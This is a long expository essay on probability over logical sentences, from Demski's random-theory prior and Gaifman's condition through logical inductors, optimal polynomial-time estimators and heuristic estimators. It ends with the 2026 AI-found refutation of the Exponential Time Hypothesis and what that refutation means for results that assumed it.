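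Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) describes how to draw a complete theory at random. A random grammar generates sentences symbol by symbol, so short sentences come up more often than long ones. Each sentence is added to a sequence unless it provably contradicts the sentences already there. A sentence's probability is the chance that it is ever added. Eisenstat's later prior defines probability the same way, but it rejects only sentences whose contradictions can be found with truth tables.

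This stricter check makes the distribution coherent. A provable sentence never contradicts the sentences already kept, so the process is certain to add it eventually. If the sequence contains A, and A implies B, then no sentence kept later can rule out B, so the sequence eventually contains B too. B is therefore at least as probable as A.

No program can carry out the check, because no general procedure can tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* notes that the exact process would need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program stops. Demski's program instead estimates the probability of a sentence A in repeated rounds:

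1. Start with an empty list and a slightly longer time limit than in the last round.
2. Add a random sentence to the list.
3. Search the list for a contradiction until time runs out. If the search finds one, remove the new sentence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list contains A or not-A, and record which.

The fraction of rounds that end in A approaches A's probability. Every contradiction takes a finite time to find, so the search misses fewer of them as the time limit grows.

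Suppose A is a logical truth, but the search doesn't find a contradiction in not-A until after round 100. If half of the first 100 rounds end in not-A, the estimated probability of A is then 50%. Every later round ends in A. The program keeps its old results, so the estimate is 95% after 1,000 rounds and 99.5% after 10,000.

Before the search finds the proof, the program treats A like any sentence that has no proof and estimates its probability from how well it fits the evidence. If A is a general claim, Demski expects the estimate to rise as more instances of A turn out to be true, though he says he cannot make this precise without further assumptions.

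The program finds its own theorems, so errors can only come from its search. Missing a contradiction for a while does no lasting harm, but reporting a false one is worse. If a bug makes the search report a contradiction whenever A is on the list, the estimate for A falls towards zero. The program draws a new theory each round, so once somebody fixes the bug, correct rounds eventually outnumber the bad ones and the estimate recovers. A logical inductor cannot recover this way from a false entry on its list.

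### Learning a general law from its instances

Demski acknowledges a drawback of his distribution. The probability it assigns to a general claim need not approach 1, even if a reasoner checks more and more instances of the claim and finds them all true.

The program q looks for a PA proof of 0 = 1 and never stops. For every number n, PA proves that q has not stopped after n steps. But "q stops" is still consistent with PA, so the random process sometimes keeps it. The probability of "q never stops" therefore stays below 1, however long q runs.

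This is possible because the first-order axioms of PA cannot express that 0, 1, 2 and so on are all the numbers there are. The axioms also hold in structures with extra "numbers" that come after all the ordinary ones. In some of these structures q stops at an extra number, even though it never stops at step 1, 2, 3 or any other ordinary step.

Gaifman's condition excludes such cases. It requires the probability of a universal claim to be the limit of the probabilities of its finite conjunctions:

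Pr(every number has property F) = lim Pr(F(0) and F(1) and … and F(n)), as n grows.

A reasoner who is certain of every theorem of PA and meets this condition must be certain that q never stops.

The condition matters for learning too. Suppose a reasoner gives a probability of 10% to the claim that a program f outputs 0 on every input, and 90% to the hypothesis that each output is a fair coin toss between 0 and 1. After ten zeros, her probability for the claim is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/1024), or about 99%. Now suppose she moves 5 of the other 90 percentage points to theories in which f outputs 0 on every ordinary number but "some output is not 0" is true. No observation can rule these theories out, so her probability for the claim can never exceed 0.1/0.15, or two thirds.

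Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, wanted a distribution that avoids this ceiling. They asked how to assign probabilities to other sentences when some sentences already have them. The assignment should agree with the given probabilities, reduce to ordinary deduction when those are all 0 or 1, allow Bayesian learning, and let a reasoner become confident of a general law from its instances. They worked in higher-order logic, which can express claims about all functions as well as all individuals.

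They proved that a distribution can learn every such law if and only if it meets two conditions. The first is Gaifman's. The second, which they name after the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, is that every sentence that could be true has a probability above zero. Philosophers call a distribution that meets this second condition non-dogmatic, since no amount of evidence can raise a probability from zero.

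For Hutter and colleagues, a sentence "could be true" if it is true in some structure where the nameable objects are enough to tell any two nameable functions apart. They require more than consistency because some consistent sentences are true only in structures with extra, unnameable objects. If consistency were enough, the second condition would require a positive probability for some of these sentences, while Gaifman's condition requires their probability to be zero.

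Distributions that meet both conditions exist. To construct one, we list every sentence that could be true in this sense and choose for each one a structure in which it is true. We give the first structure a weight of 1/2, the second 1/6, the third 1/12, and the ith 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights add up to 1, and every sentence on the list gets a positive probability. This construction isn't an algorithm, because no program can tell which sentences belong on the list.

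The given probabilities can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, but a reasoner who gives the axioms a probability of 1 cannot enter a theorem from a fallible prover at 98%. Coherence requires the theorem to have a probability of 1 too, so no distribution fits both figures. She can doubt the theorem only if she also doubts the axioms.

### Why Gaifman's condition is out of reach

Demski objected to Gaifman's condition in July 2013, in an online discussion that Laurent (2013) opened, titled *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*. Suppose a reasoner who meets the condition learns all the basic facts about particular numbers, such as 2 + 3 = 5. She can then establish any true claim that some number has a checkable property, since one example is enough. Gaifman's condition makes her certain of any true claim that all numbers have such a property. Repeating these two steps settles claims of the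 form "for every number there is another such that", and then more complex ones, until she is certain of every truth of arithmetic. No program can achieve this, even by a series of improving estimates.

Marcus Hutter replied that the distribution modeled learning from examples, not uncertainty about unprovable truths. He called it a "gold standard" to approximate and knew of no other method that learned general laws correctly. Someone who doubted that 1 + 1 = 2 could treat the Peano axioms as hypotheses and individual sums as data, and her confidence in the axioms would then approach 1. Computed results would therefore be evidence for a theory, much as measurements are in physics. But because she conditions on each result, a single wrong one, such as 2 + 2 = 5, would permanently reduce the probability of the axioms to zero.

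Mercier and colleagues formalize the difficulty as a theorem about the framework of Gaifman and Snir (1982). This framework extends the language of arithmetic with symbols for empirical matters, such as whether the fiftieth swan is white. Its structures all share the ordinary natural numbers and differ only in how they interpret the empirical symbols. Every sentence that is true in all of these structures gets probability 1, including every truth of arithmetic, so only empirical matters are uncertain.

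No formula of arithmetic can define such a probability function. The proof assumes that one does and derives a contradiction:

1. A probability may be an irrational number, so the formula defines it through fractions. For each sentence φ and each n, it gives a fraction g(φ, n) that lies within 2^(−n) of Pr(φ).
2. If φ is a true sentence of arithmetic, Pr(φ) is 1, so g(φ, n) is within 2^(−n) of 1 for every n.
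3. If φ is false, Pr(φ) is 0. Then g(φ, 2) is at most 1/4, which is not within 1/4 of 1.
4. The condition "g(φ, n) is within 2^(−n) of 1 for every n" therefore picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, and a formula can express it.
5. Tarski's theorem rules out any such formula. If there were one, Gödel's method would produce a sentence that is true exactly when the formula does not pick it out.

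A formula of arithmetic can define anything that a program can compute or approach through a series of revised guesses. No program can compute the Gaifman–Snir probabilities or approach them in this way.

Gaifman and Snir knew this and proposed counting a probability function as definable if a formula defines its values for simple empirical sentences, such as "swan 50 is white and swan 51 is not", because these values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of including arithmetic. Scientists want probabilities for hypotheses that contain mathematics, and no formula extends the values for simple sentences to all such hypotheses.

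They also show that Gaifman's condition was already implicit in the framework. If every object in every structure has a name, a claim about all objects has the same content as its instances taken together, and the condition follows from the other axioms. Allowing structures with extra numbers while keeping the condition would not help, because any distribution that satisfies the condition and is certain of PA's theorems must give every true arithmetical sentence probability 1 and every false one probability 0, by much the same argument as Demski's.

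### Certainty about simple laws only

A weaker form of Gaifman's condition covers only the simplest general claims, such as "program p never stops on input 7". Such a claim has infinitely many instances, one for each number of steps, and a reasoner can check any of them. Will Sawin and Demski studied this weakening at a workshop in July 2013. According to MIRI's *New report* of December 2014, they proved that if a computable series of estimates has some plausible coherence properties and converges to 1 on all such truths, it must converge to arbitrarily low probabilities for some truths of the next kind up. Claims of that kind include "p stops on every input" and Goodstein's theorem.

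An argument about programs shows why. Suppose the limiting probabilities are coherent and equal 1 for every true claim that a program never stops on a given input.

1. If p runs forever on some input, the claim that it does so has probability 1. "p stops on every input" contradicts that claim, so it has probability 0.
2. Suppose every true claim of the form "p stops on every input" had a probability of at least 1%.
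3. A program could then watch the estimates for such a claim and answer "true" whenever the current estimate was above 0.5% and "false" otherwise. For every p, its answers would eventually settle on the right one.
4. Logicians have proved that no program can do this, even if it may change its mind any finite number of times.

Some true claims of this form must therefore have a probability below 1%, and the same argument works for any other positive threshold. No computable sequence of estimates can be coherent in the limit, assign certainty to the simplest laws, and give other truths a reasonable minimum probability.

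I think the certainty is the best of the three to give up. A reasoner who assigns 95% to "q never stops" is only a little too cautious, but giving a true claim a probability of one in a million is a serious error, and the reasoner may act on it.

### Requiring certainty only of what is provable

Mercier and colleagues' own weakening drops Gaifman's condition and requires only coherence over PA: every theorem has probability 1, and if PA proves that two sentences are not both true, the probability of their disjunction is the sum of their probabilities. These requirements don't involve truth, so Tarski's theorem is no longer an obstacle.

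A formula can define probabilities of this kind. The construction starts with PA and goes through all sentences in a fixed order, adding each sentence, or its negation if the theory so far refutes the sentence. The resulting theory is complete, and one can give probability 1 to every sentence in it and 0 to all others. A program can approach this theory by assuming that there is no refutation until it finds one, then revising its later choices. Its answer on each sentence changes only finitely many times.

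Someone who starts with a single complete theory has nothing left to learn, so Mercier and colleagues build several, each from different empirical claims, and mix them. If a reasoner gives half the weight to a theory in which the first swan is white and half to one in which it isn't, looking at the swan changes her probabilities.

However, no program can compute probabilities that follow these rules. If one could, a program could also compute a complete theory. For any sentence A, at least one of A and not-A has a positive probability, so the program calculates both to more and more decimal places until one is clearly above zero, and keeps that one. If it keeps A, it then does the same for "A and B" and "A and not-B". If the first of these has a probability of exactly 0, no number of decimal places will prove it, but the calculation for the other will eventually show a positive figure. The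 program keeps that one and goes on to the next sentence.

The sentences the program has kept have positive joint probability with PA, so they never contradict PA or each other. The program would therefore compute a complete, consistent extension of PA. The incompleteness theorem rules this out, because such a program would give a consistent formal system that settles every question of arithmetic.

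A program also cannot give every sentence a series of estimates that only rise towards its probability. If it had such estimates for both φ and not-φ, it could subtract those for not-φ from 1 to get estimates that only fall towards the probability of φ. It could then compute that probability by waiting until the rising and falling estimates were close enough together.

### Coherence among the sentences considered

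Mercier and colleagues suggest studying reasoners who must conclude B only after they have learned both A and that A implies B. This is close to Garber's condition. According to Demski's 2012 paper, Gaifman took a similar approach in 2004. He assigned probabilities only to a finite set of sentences and required consistency only along deductions whose every step is in the set.

Suppose a reasoner's set of sentences contains A, "if A then B", "if B then C", and C, but not B. She may be certain of the first three and still give C even odds, because deducing C requires B. When she reads a proof that includes B, she adds B to her set and must then give C a probability of 1. She can therefore be uncertain of a theorem until a proof brings the missing steps to her attention.

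The premises can also be doubtful. She might give A 95%, "if A then B" 99% and "if B then C" 98%. C can be false only if at least one of these premises is false, so once B is in the set, C must have a probability of at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.01 − 0.02, or 92%. This bound allows for mistakes in what she takes from others, but not for mistakes in her own logic. If she wrongly believes that C follows from the premises, she applies the same bound without justification.

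In 2014 Paul Christiano, then a student at Berkeley, proposed an algorithm that likewise requires coherence only among the sentences considered so far. According to MIRI's *New report* of June 2014, the hard part was relaxing logical consistency enough for a bounded reasoner without losing useful inferences or correct updating. The algorithm is tractable, unlike all of the distributions over complete theories.

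Christiano also treated mathematical theories as hidden structure that constrains what people observe in the physical world. On that view, a calculator's display is evidence about a sum, just as a thermometer's reading is evidence about the temperature. The reasoner observes only what the display showed, so it can account for a faulty calculator if it assigns some probability to a fault.

### Computable prices with an uncomputable limit

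Logical inductors relax coherence differently, since their prices have to be coherent only in the limit. Over PA, the limiting prices obey Mercier and colleagues' weaker rules, so no program can compute the limiting prices, although a program can compute the prices for any given day.

The limiting prices also violate Gaifman's condition. For every n, the price of "q has not stopped after n steps" approaches $1, but the limiting price of "q never stops" is below $1 because PA leaves that sentence undecided. Violating the condition lets the inductor avoid an important part of the problem that Sawin and Demski found. If the inductor's list belongs to a sound theory, no true sentence has a limiting price of zero.

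Mercier and colleagues think that a probability a program can only approach is as useless to finite beings as one that no formula defines. They note that statisticians also rely on long-run guarantees, but usually know how fast their estimates converge. This is a fair complaint about the limit, and it also applies to logical inductors, because nobody can compute how fast they converge. It is less convincing against the prices a logical inductor assigns along the way, which can reflect a pattern long before anyone finds a proof.

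In notes on a workshop about such distributions, the mathematician Jeremy Hahn proposes that someone who learns that 90% of a sequence of claims are true should give each claim a probability of about 0.9, unless logic settles it. Hahn says that earlier distributions, including Demski's, fail this test. Suppose Demski's random process begins with the statement that exactly 90 of a program's first 100 outputs are 0. The process tends to draw short sentences first, so it soon reaches "output 3 is 0" or the negation. Both are still consistent with the statement, and it keeps whichever comes first. The probability that output 3 is 0 is therefore much closer to one half than to 0.9, and outputs with longer names must be 0 more often to bring the total to 90.

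A reasoner who used this distribution to judge the claims of a prover with a known error rate would trust the simplest claims least, only because their sentences are short. A logical inductor can instead learn the prover's true error rate.

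## Estimating from arguments that fall short of proof

A quick calculation, like a prover's success rate, is evidence for a claim whose proof nobody has checked. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, imagines a car passing with the number plate 7614829. A friend bets that the number is composite, offering $10 if it is prime against $1 if it isn't. About 6.3% of numbers of that size are prime. This one is odd, which doubles the chance, and mental arithmetic shows that neither 3 nor 5 divides it, which multiplies the chance by 3/2 and then by 5/4. The result is about 24% (Kosoy, who rounds earlier, gets 22%), and the bet is worth taking if the chance is above about 9%. In this case the number is composite (271 × 28,099), so taking the bet loses $1.

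### Doing as well as any fast program

One number can't show whether 24% was a good estimate. Kosoy therefore scores an estimator over a whole class of questions. For each size k, a probability distribution generates a random yes-or-no question x. Let a(x) be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The estimator P must run in time polynomial in k, and it is optimal if every rival Q that also runs in polynomial time satisfies

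E[(P(x) − a(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − a(x))²] + ε(k).

Here E is the average over questions of size k, and ε(k) is an allowance that shrinks faster than every power of 1/k.

A stricter condition uses tests instead of rivals. A test S is a fast program that gives each question a weight, say between −1 and 1. The condition requires the average of (P(x) − a(x)) × S(x) to be close to zero for every test, so no fast program can pick out questions on which the estimates are predictably too high or too low.

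Suppose someone assigns a 24% probability of being prime to every seven-digit number not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A test gives weight 1 to multiples of 7 and weight 0 to all other numbers. One in seven of her numbers is a multiple of 7, and none of those is prime, so her average weighted error is 0.24/7, or about 0.034. To pass the test, she must lower her estimate to 0 for the multiples of 7, and then raise it to 28% for the rest.

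The two conditions are closely related. If a test finds an average bias of b, subtracting b × S(x) from the estimates lowers their average squared error by at least b². So if no rival can lower the average squared error by more than 0.0001, no test can find an average bias above 0.01. Kosoy proves a version of this, and the converse, for programs that may use a short string of extra information.

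Optimal estimates behave much like probabilities. The estimates for two mutually exclusive claims add up to the estimate that at least one of them is true, and the usual formula for conditional probability works as long as the condition isn't too rare. The estimates are also calibrated. Among questions that get an estimate between 20% and 30%, the share whose answer is yes ends up in or very near that range, if such questions aren't too rare.

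All these guarantees hold on average over the chosen distribution. An optimal estimator can be wrong about every question of a kind the distribution almost never produces, so someone who chooses the questions can fool it without saying anything false. Kosoy also doubts that a sentence such as "there are no odd perfect numbers" has a meaningful probability. Nobody can say in advance how long it will take to settle such a sentence, and anyone who accepts a proof as settling it must be certain that the underlying theory is consistent.

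The number plate is a poor example of the formal theory. Mathematicians have had a polynomial-time test for primes since 2002, so an optimal estimator of whether large numbers are prime must be almost exactly right. Optimal estimators give intermediate estimates only where no fast program can find the answer. Kosoy's example is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, though nobody has proved that such functions exist. For some one-way functions, no fast program can use the output to guess a particular yes-or-no fact about the input much better than chance, so the optimal estimate is always 1/2.

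Kosoy gives a method, practical at least in principle, for problems where someone can quickly generate random questions, each with an answer that is right on average. The estimator tries every program up to a certain length on these examples and uses the one with the smallest squared error.

Because the answers need only be right on average, the prover that supplies them can make some mistakes. Suppose it reverses 2% of its answers at random, regardless of the question. The recorded answer then averages 0.98 when the truth is yes and 0.02 when it is no. Subtracting 0.02 from each record and dividing by 0.96 brings these averages to exactly 1 and 0, so the errors cancel. But if the prover always gets some recognisable kind of question wrong, the errors don't cancel. The winning program will make the same mistake, which can't be detected from the examples.

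### Twin primes below a million

Kosoy's method needs many similar questions, whereas Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, look for a way to estimate a single quantity from arguments about it. They start from a common habit in number theory. If we know the probabilities of A and B but not how they are related, we treat them as independent and multiply to estimate the probability of both. We revise the estimate when someone points out a connection.

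Their main example is estimating how many pairs of twin primes, x and x + 2, lie below one million. A number near one million is prime with probability 1/ln(1,000,000), or about 1 in 14. If x and x + 2 are prime independently of each other, both are prime about once in 191 cases, which gives about 5,240 pairs. The table shows how further arguments change this estimate.

| Argument added | Estimated pairs below 1,000,000 |
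|---|---|
| None: treat x and x + 2 as independent | 5,240 |
| x and x + 2 are both odd or both even | 10,480 |
| Multiples of 3 | 7,860 |
| Multiples of 5 | 7,370 |
| Multiples of 7 | 7,160 |
| Multiples of all larger primes | 6,920 |
| Smaller numbers are more often prime | 8,250 |

If x is a prime above 2, x + 2 is odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. The correction for 3 lowers the estimate. For a random integer x, 3 divides neither x nor x + 2 only when x leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3, which has probability 1/3. Independence would give 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the correction multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16, for 7 it is 35/36, and the product of the corrections for all primes, including the doubling, is about 1.32.

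The last line corrects a different mistake. The earlier figures are based on the density of primes near a million, but primes are more common among smaller numbers, and about 1 in 7 numbers near 1,000 is prime. Replacing N/(ln N)² with the integral of 1/(ln t)² from 2 to N allows for this and gives about 8,250. The true count is 8,169, so the final estimate is about 1% too high.

Some steps made the estimate worse. After the correction for 3 it was only about 310 too low, but after the valid arguments about 5, 7 and the larger primes it was about 1,250 too low. Until then, the missing corrections had partly offset the mistake about small numbers. Christiano and colleagues think that no estimator, however good, is guaranteed to get closer to the truth with every valid argument.

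Similar reasoning works outside number theory. SHA-256 is a standard procedure that scrambles data into 256 bits. If each output behaves like 256 independent coin tosses, and the outputs are independent of one another, the probability that at least one 256-bit input produces all zeros is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Logic already determines whether such an input exists, but this estimate requires neither a proof nor a sample of similar cases.

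### When independence fails

Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways such an estimate can be wrong. It can be wrong by chance. For example, the argument predicts about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but finding none would not be surprising. It can also be wrong because of a connection that everyone has missed and that the probabilities therefore don't account for.

For x and x + 1, the first line of the table again gives 5,240 pairs of primes below a million and, with probability 1, infinitely many in all. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. This fact about even numbers takes the probability of infinitely many pairs from 1 to 0, which conditioning cannot do.

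Some failures are much harder to notice. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman's thesis, mentions an argument of this type for Fermat's Last Theorem, which Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam gave in 1971, long before Wiles's proof. A simple version starts with the roughly N³ ways to choose a, b and c of size about N. For an exponent n, aⁿ + bⁿ − cⁿ has size about Nⁿ, so if these values were random, about N³/Nⁿ of the choices would give zero. For fourth powers this is 1/N, which shrinks fast enough that we should expect few solutions or none. For cubes it stays constant each time N doubles, so we should expect infinitely many. But the estimate leaves out structure in the cubes, and there are in fact no solutions, as Leonhard Euler showed in the eighteenth century with a proof whose gap others later filled.

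A false assumption of independence can still lead to a correct answer. To derive the density of primes, Christiano and colleagues treat divisibility by each smaller prime as independent, so that x is prime with a probability equal to the product of (1 − 1/p) over all primes p below x. They then solve for the density consistent with this formula and get 1/ln x, which is correct. But Franz Mertens proved in 1874 that the product over the actual primes is close to 0.56/ln x. The events are not independent, since a number can't have two prime factors larger than its square root.

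It is hard to measure how often the method works. Christiano and colleagues sampled from a Wikipedia category of 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously. Without a formal definition of a good argument, they couldn't check how often someone could find an equally convincing argument for a false conclusion.

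### Rules for a heuristic estimator

A proof checker takes a claim and a proposed proof, and gives no verdict if the proof is invalid. Christiano and colleagues want a program that takes a quantity X and any set of arguments about it, and always returns a best guess. They call such a program a heuristic estimator and propose six rules for it:

- Its estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of 2X + 3Y is twice its estimate of X plus three times its estimate of Y, and so on for other sums.
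- For any proof that X is at least 0, there is a matching argument that keeps the estimate at or above 0, whatever other arguments the program receives.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument connects X with Y, the estimate of X × Y is the product of the separate estimates.

In 2022 they knew of no program that obeyed all six. One simple candidate that fails accepts only proofs that X lies between two bounds, and returns the midpoint as its estimate. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The product AB is between 0 and 1, so the program estimates it at 1/2. It gives the same estimate for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). The four products always add up to 1, but their estimates add up to 2.

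The rule about repetition prevents the easy mistake of counting an argument again each time a language model repeats it. The rule about order rules out one of the troll's methods, but he can still choose which arguments to present. Suppose X is the number of even digits among 100 remote digits of pi, and the default estimate is 50. The troll computes all the digits, finds exactly 50 even ones, and gives the program the calculations for 30 of these. All 30 are correct and relevant, so the estimate becomes 30 plus half of the remaining 70, or 65. This is the problem of filtered evidence again, because the program has no record of how he chose the calculations.

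*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes the further rule that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that 65 was probably 15 too high, it should already have returned 50. The rule is sensible, but it helps with the digits only if the inputs include some argument about the person's choice. The paper also discusses a "no-coincidence principle", that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it. If the principle is false, some estimates might stay wrong even after the estimator has received every good argument.

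The rules treat proofs differently from other arguments. A later argument can overturn a mistaken assumption of independence. But if a bug makes the program accept an invalid proof that X is at least 0, the third rule prevents any later argument from bringing the estimate below 0.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI system that makes a similar exception for proofs. The system would estimate the probability of statements, including mathematical ones, and could use a proof sketch to become more confident of a conjecture. It would record most of what it reads in the form "someone claimed x", so a false theorem in a journal need not mislead it, but it would record proved statements and the results of executed computations as facts. The design also requires that nobody has selected the data to mislead the system.

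### Promises and rewards

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives proofs no special status. Its agent learns only from the rewards of its choices. Each day it chooses one of several options, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. For example, the reward for one option might be the 10^100th binary digit of pi, and the reward for the other a certain 0.6. The only way to follow Bayesian decision theory here is to compute the digit, but for an agent that can't, taking the 0.6 seems right.

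A hypothesis, in this theory, is a program that recommends an option each day and promises a reward. The agent must follow two rules:

1. In the long run, her estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards she receives.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than she estimates on infinitely many days, she must keep testing it by following its recommendations. Its record on those tests, meaning total rewards minus total promises, must fall without limit.

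The second rule stops her from ignoring good advice. Suppose that on day t she can take either the 2^t-th binary digit of pi or a fixed sum, which is 0.3 on odd days and 0.7 on even days, and that she can't predict the digits better than chance. One hypothesis recommends the fixed sum and promises exactly that amount. Its record stays at zero, so from some day on, her estimate must be at least the sum on offer.

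Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. It earns 0.5 on average, so its record rises by about 1 every 100 tests, and her estimates must eventually be at least 0.49. The same goes for promises of 0.499 and 0.4999. In the long run she therefore has to estimate about 0.5 or more on odd days and 0.7 or more on even days. By the first rule she must then earn about 0.6 on average, which she can do only by nearly always taking the digit on odd days and the fixed sum on even days.

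If a hypothesis predicts a payoff of 1 from every digit, the actual total falls about 50 short after 100 tests, so the reasoner can reject it. She has to keep testing it forever, but she can do so less and less often, so that the average loss from testing approaches zero.

The theory can treat a theorem prover as one more source of advice. Suppose a hypothesis bets on whatever the prover prints, and 98% of these bets pay 1 while the others pay nothing. Over 100 tests, the hypothesis's record falls by about 2 if it promises 1 on each bet, and rises by about 1 if it promises 0.97. The agent therefore learns to value these bets at about 0.98 without any trusted core to settle the claims, provided that the prover's errors don't coincide with the agent's tests. If a later release of the prover is much worse, the promise of 0.97 starts to fail and the agent can stop relying on it. A logical inductor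 has no such way to reduce its trust in the deductive process.

The approach also handles some bets about the agent herself. Suppose one option pays 1/2, and another pays 1 if her own program picks the first option and 0 otherwise. If she knew all logical truths, she would know which option she was going to pick and that the other would pay more. A hypothesis that always recommends the first option and promises 1/2 always delivers that amount, so under the two rules she earns 1/2 on average and learns to pick the first option almost always.

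In return, she gives up a coherent set of probabilities for sentences and has only estimates of the reward from each option. Claims that nobody can ever settle, such as Goodstein's theorem for someone who accepts only PA, produce no rewards for her to learn from. She also pursues each day's reward without considering how her choice affects later days. The guarantees hold only in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their theory can't tell anyone what odds to accept on a single conjecture such as Goldbach's, and that no theory could do this in practice.

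### What each approach has to trust

Each of these approaches can do without a perfect source of theorems, but each still relies on something that it can't check.

| | What counts as evidence | Who checks it | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Random questions with answers that are right on average | Whoever supplies the examples | Random errors cancel, but systematic errors become part of the estimates |
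| Christiano and colleagues | Arguments about the quantity, including proofs | The estimator itself | A later argument can correct a missed connection, but not an invalid proof that the estimator has accepted |
| Oesterheld and colleagues | Rewards | The agent, by acting on the advice | Bad advice costs her something at each test, and she never discovers a mistake in the rewards |

If the person who pays the agent uses a faulty calculator, for instance, the agent will learn to predict the calculator's answers, even when they are wrong. For a prover whose claims somebody eventually settles with real payments, I still think her method is the safest of the three, because her trust in the prover can go down as well as up. It doesn't help with a single important conjecture, which only the second approach tries to answer.

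### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

For 27 years, computer scientists relied on a conjecture of this kind that turned out to be false. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition gives values for up to three variables and is satisfied when at least one of them has its given value. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant c above zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem in 2^(cn) steps. A stronger version, SETH, states that as conditions are allowed to include more variables, the best possible running time gets arbitrarily close to 2^n.

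Quanta Magazine (2015) reported that most researchers in the field assumed SETH was true. Piotr Indyk, who had used SETH to prove a well-known result, wrote in *On "the moral hazard of complexity-theoretic assumptions"* (2016) that his best guess, and that of most people he had asked, was that SETH is true, though this was "far from a universal opinion". SETH implies ETH, so anyone who believed SETH had to believe ETH too. Ryan Williams of MIT was a public sceptic. He told the news agency AFP that he felt vindicated when ETH was refuted, while Paturi was surprised (*Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

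On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm, found by one of their AI models, that refutes both hypotheses. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October and that Lean checked it the next day. The number of steps is 2 raised to roughly n × (log log n)/√(log n), an exponent that is eventually smaller than cn for every positive c. The number of steps still grows much faster than any polynomial, so whether P equals NP remains open.

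The main evidence for ETH had been that nobody could find a faster algorithm. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely people were to find one if ETH were false. Suppose a researcher starts at even odds. If she puts that probability at 80%, their failure raises her confidence in ETH to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%. If she puts it at 20%, her confidence rises only to 56%.

Experiments on real puzzles could not have helped test ETH. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of the type it studies gains anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, while the observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. We would therefore expect slow progress at any size a computer can handle, whether ETH was true or false. Only theorists' failure to find a better method was much evidence for ETH, and researchers who had learned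 the same techniques were likely to miss the same ideas.

Anthropic estimated that more than 800 published papers had assumed ETH, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. In NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need another look. Most results that assume ETH have the form "if ETH is true, no algorithm solves problem X quickly". These results remain true if ETH is false, but then nothing about X follows from them.

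Their proofs are more useful than their conclusions because each contains a method for translating 3-SAT puzzles into instances of X, and that method still works under a different assumption. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a weaker hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. For puzzles of length s, the hypothesis rules out running times such as 2^(s^0.99), where s is raised to a fixed power less than 1. The new algorithms are not that fast, so they don't contradict it.

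One example is the problem of finding a closed route that visits every point of a flat network exactly once. A known translation turns a puzzle of size s into a network with about s² points. An algorithm that solved the problem for networks with n points in 2^(n^0.49) steps could therefore solve the puzzle in about 2^(s^0.98) steps, which the older hypothesis rules out. This result is only slightly weaker than the one from ETH, which rules out any exponent that grows more slowly than √n.

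Finer distinctions do disappear. In one problem, the points of a network are arranged in a k-by-k grid, and the task is to choose one point from each row so that every two chosen points are linked. Trying every choice takes k^k steps, or 2^(k log k). Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains that ETH ruled out any substantially smaller exponent, whereas the hypothesis of Stearns and Hunt allows 2^k. Molter recovers many of the old results, with an extra technical condition, from a standard assumption about how hard it is to find groups of points that are all linked to one another. Stefan Szeider proposes simply assuming the old bound for the grid problem. Both assumptions are also unproved, though many people find them plausible.

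At least one accepted answer was wrong. The task in Cluster Editing is to split a network into separate groups, with every two members of a group linked, by adding or removing at most k links. Cao and Chen conjectured that an algorithm exists whose running time grows less than exponentially in k. Other researchers assumed ETH and took the conjecture to be refuted. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now proves Cao and Chen right by showing how to turn a fast algorithm for 3-SAT into one for Cluster Editing.

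*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Vertex Cover and Independent Set, two classic network problems, among those that get faster algorithms, but it reports no known speedup for several variants in which the chosen points must form a connected network. The natural way to express this requirement in 3-SAT needs about n log n variables, which is too many for the new algorithms to help. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) argues that the refutations make it more important to prove lower bounds that need no hypothesis, but for general computers such proofs are far beyond current techniques.

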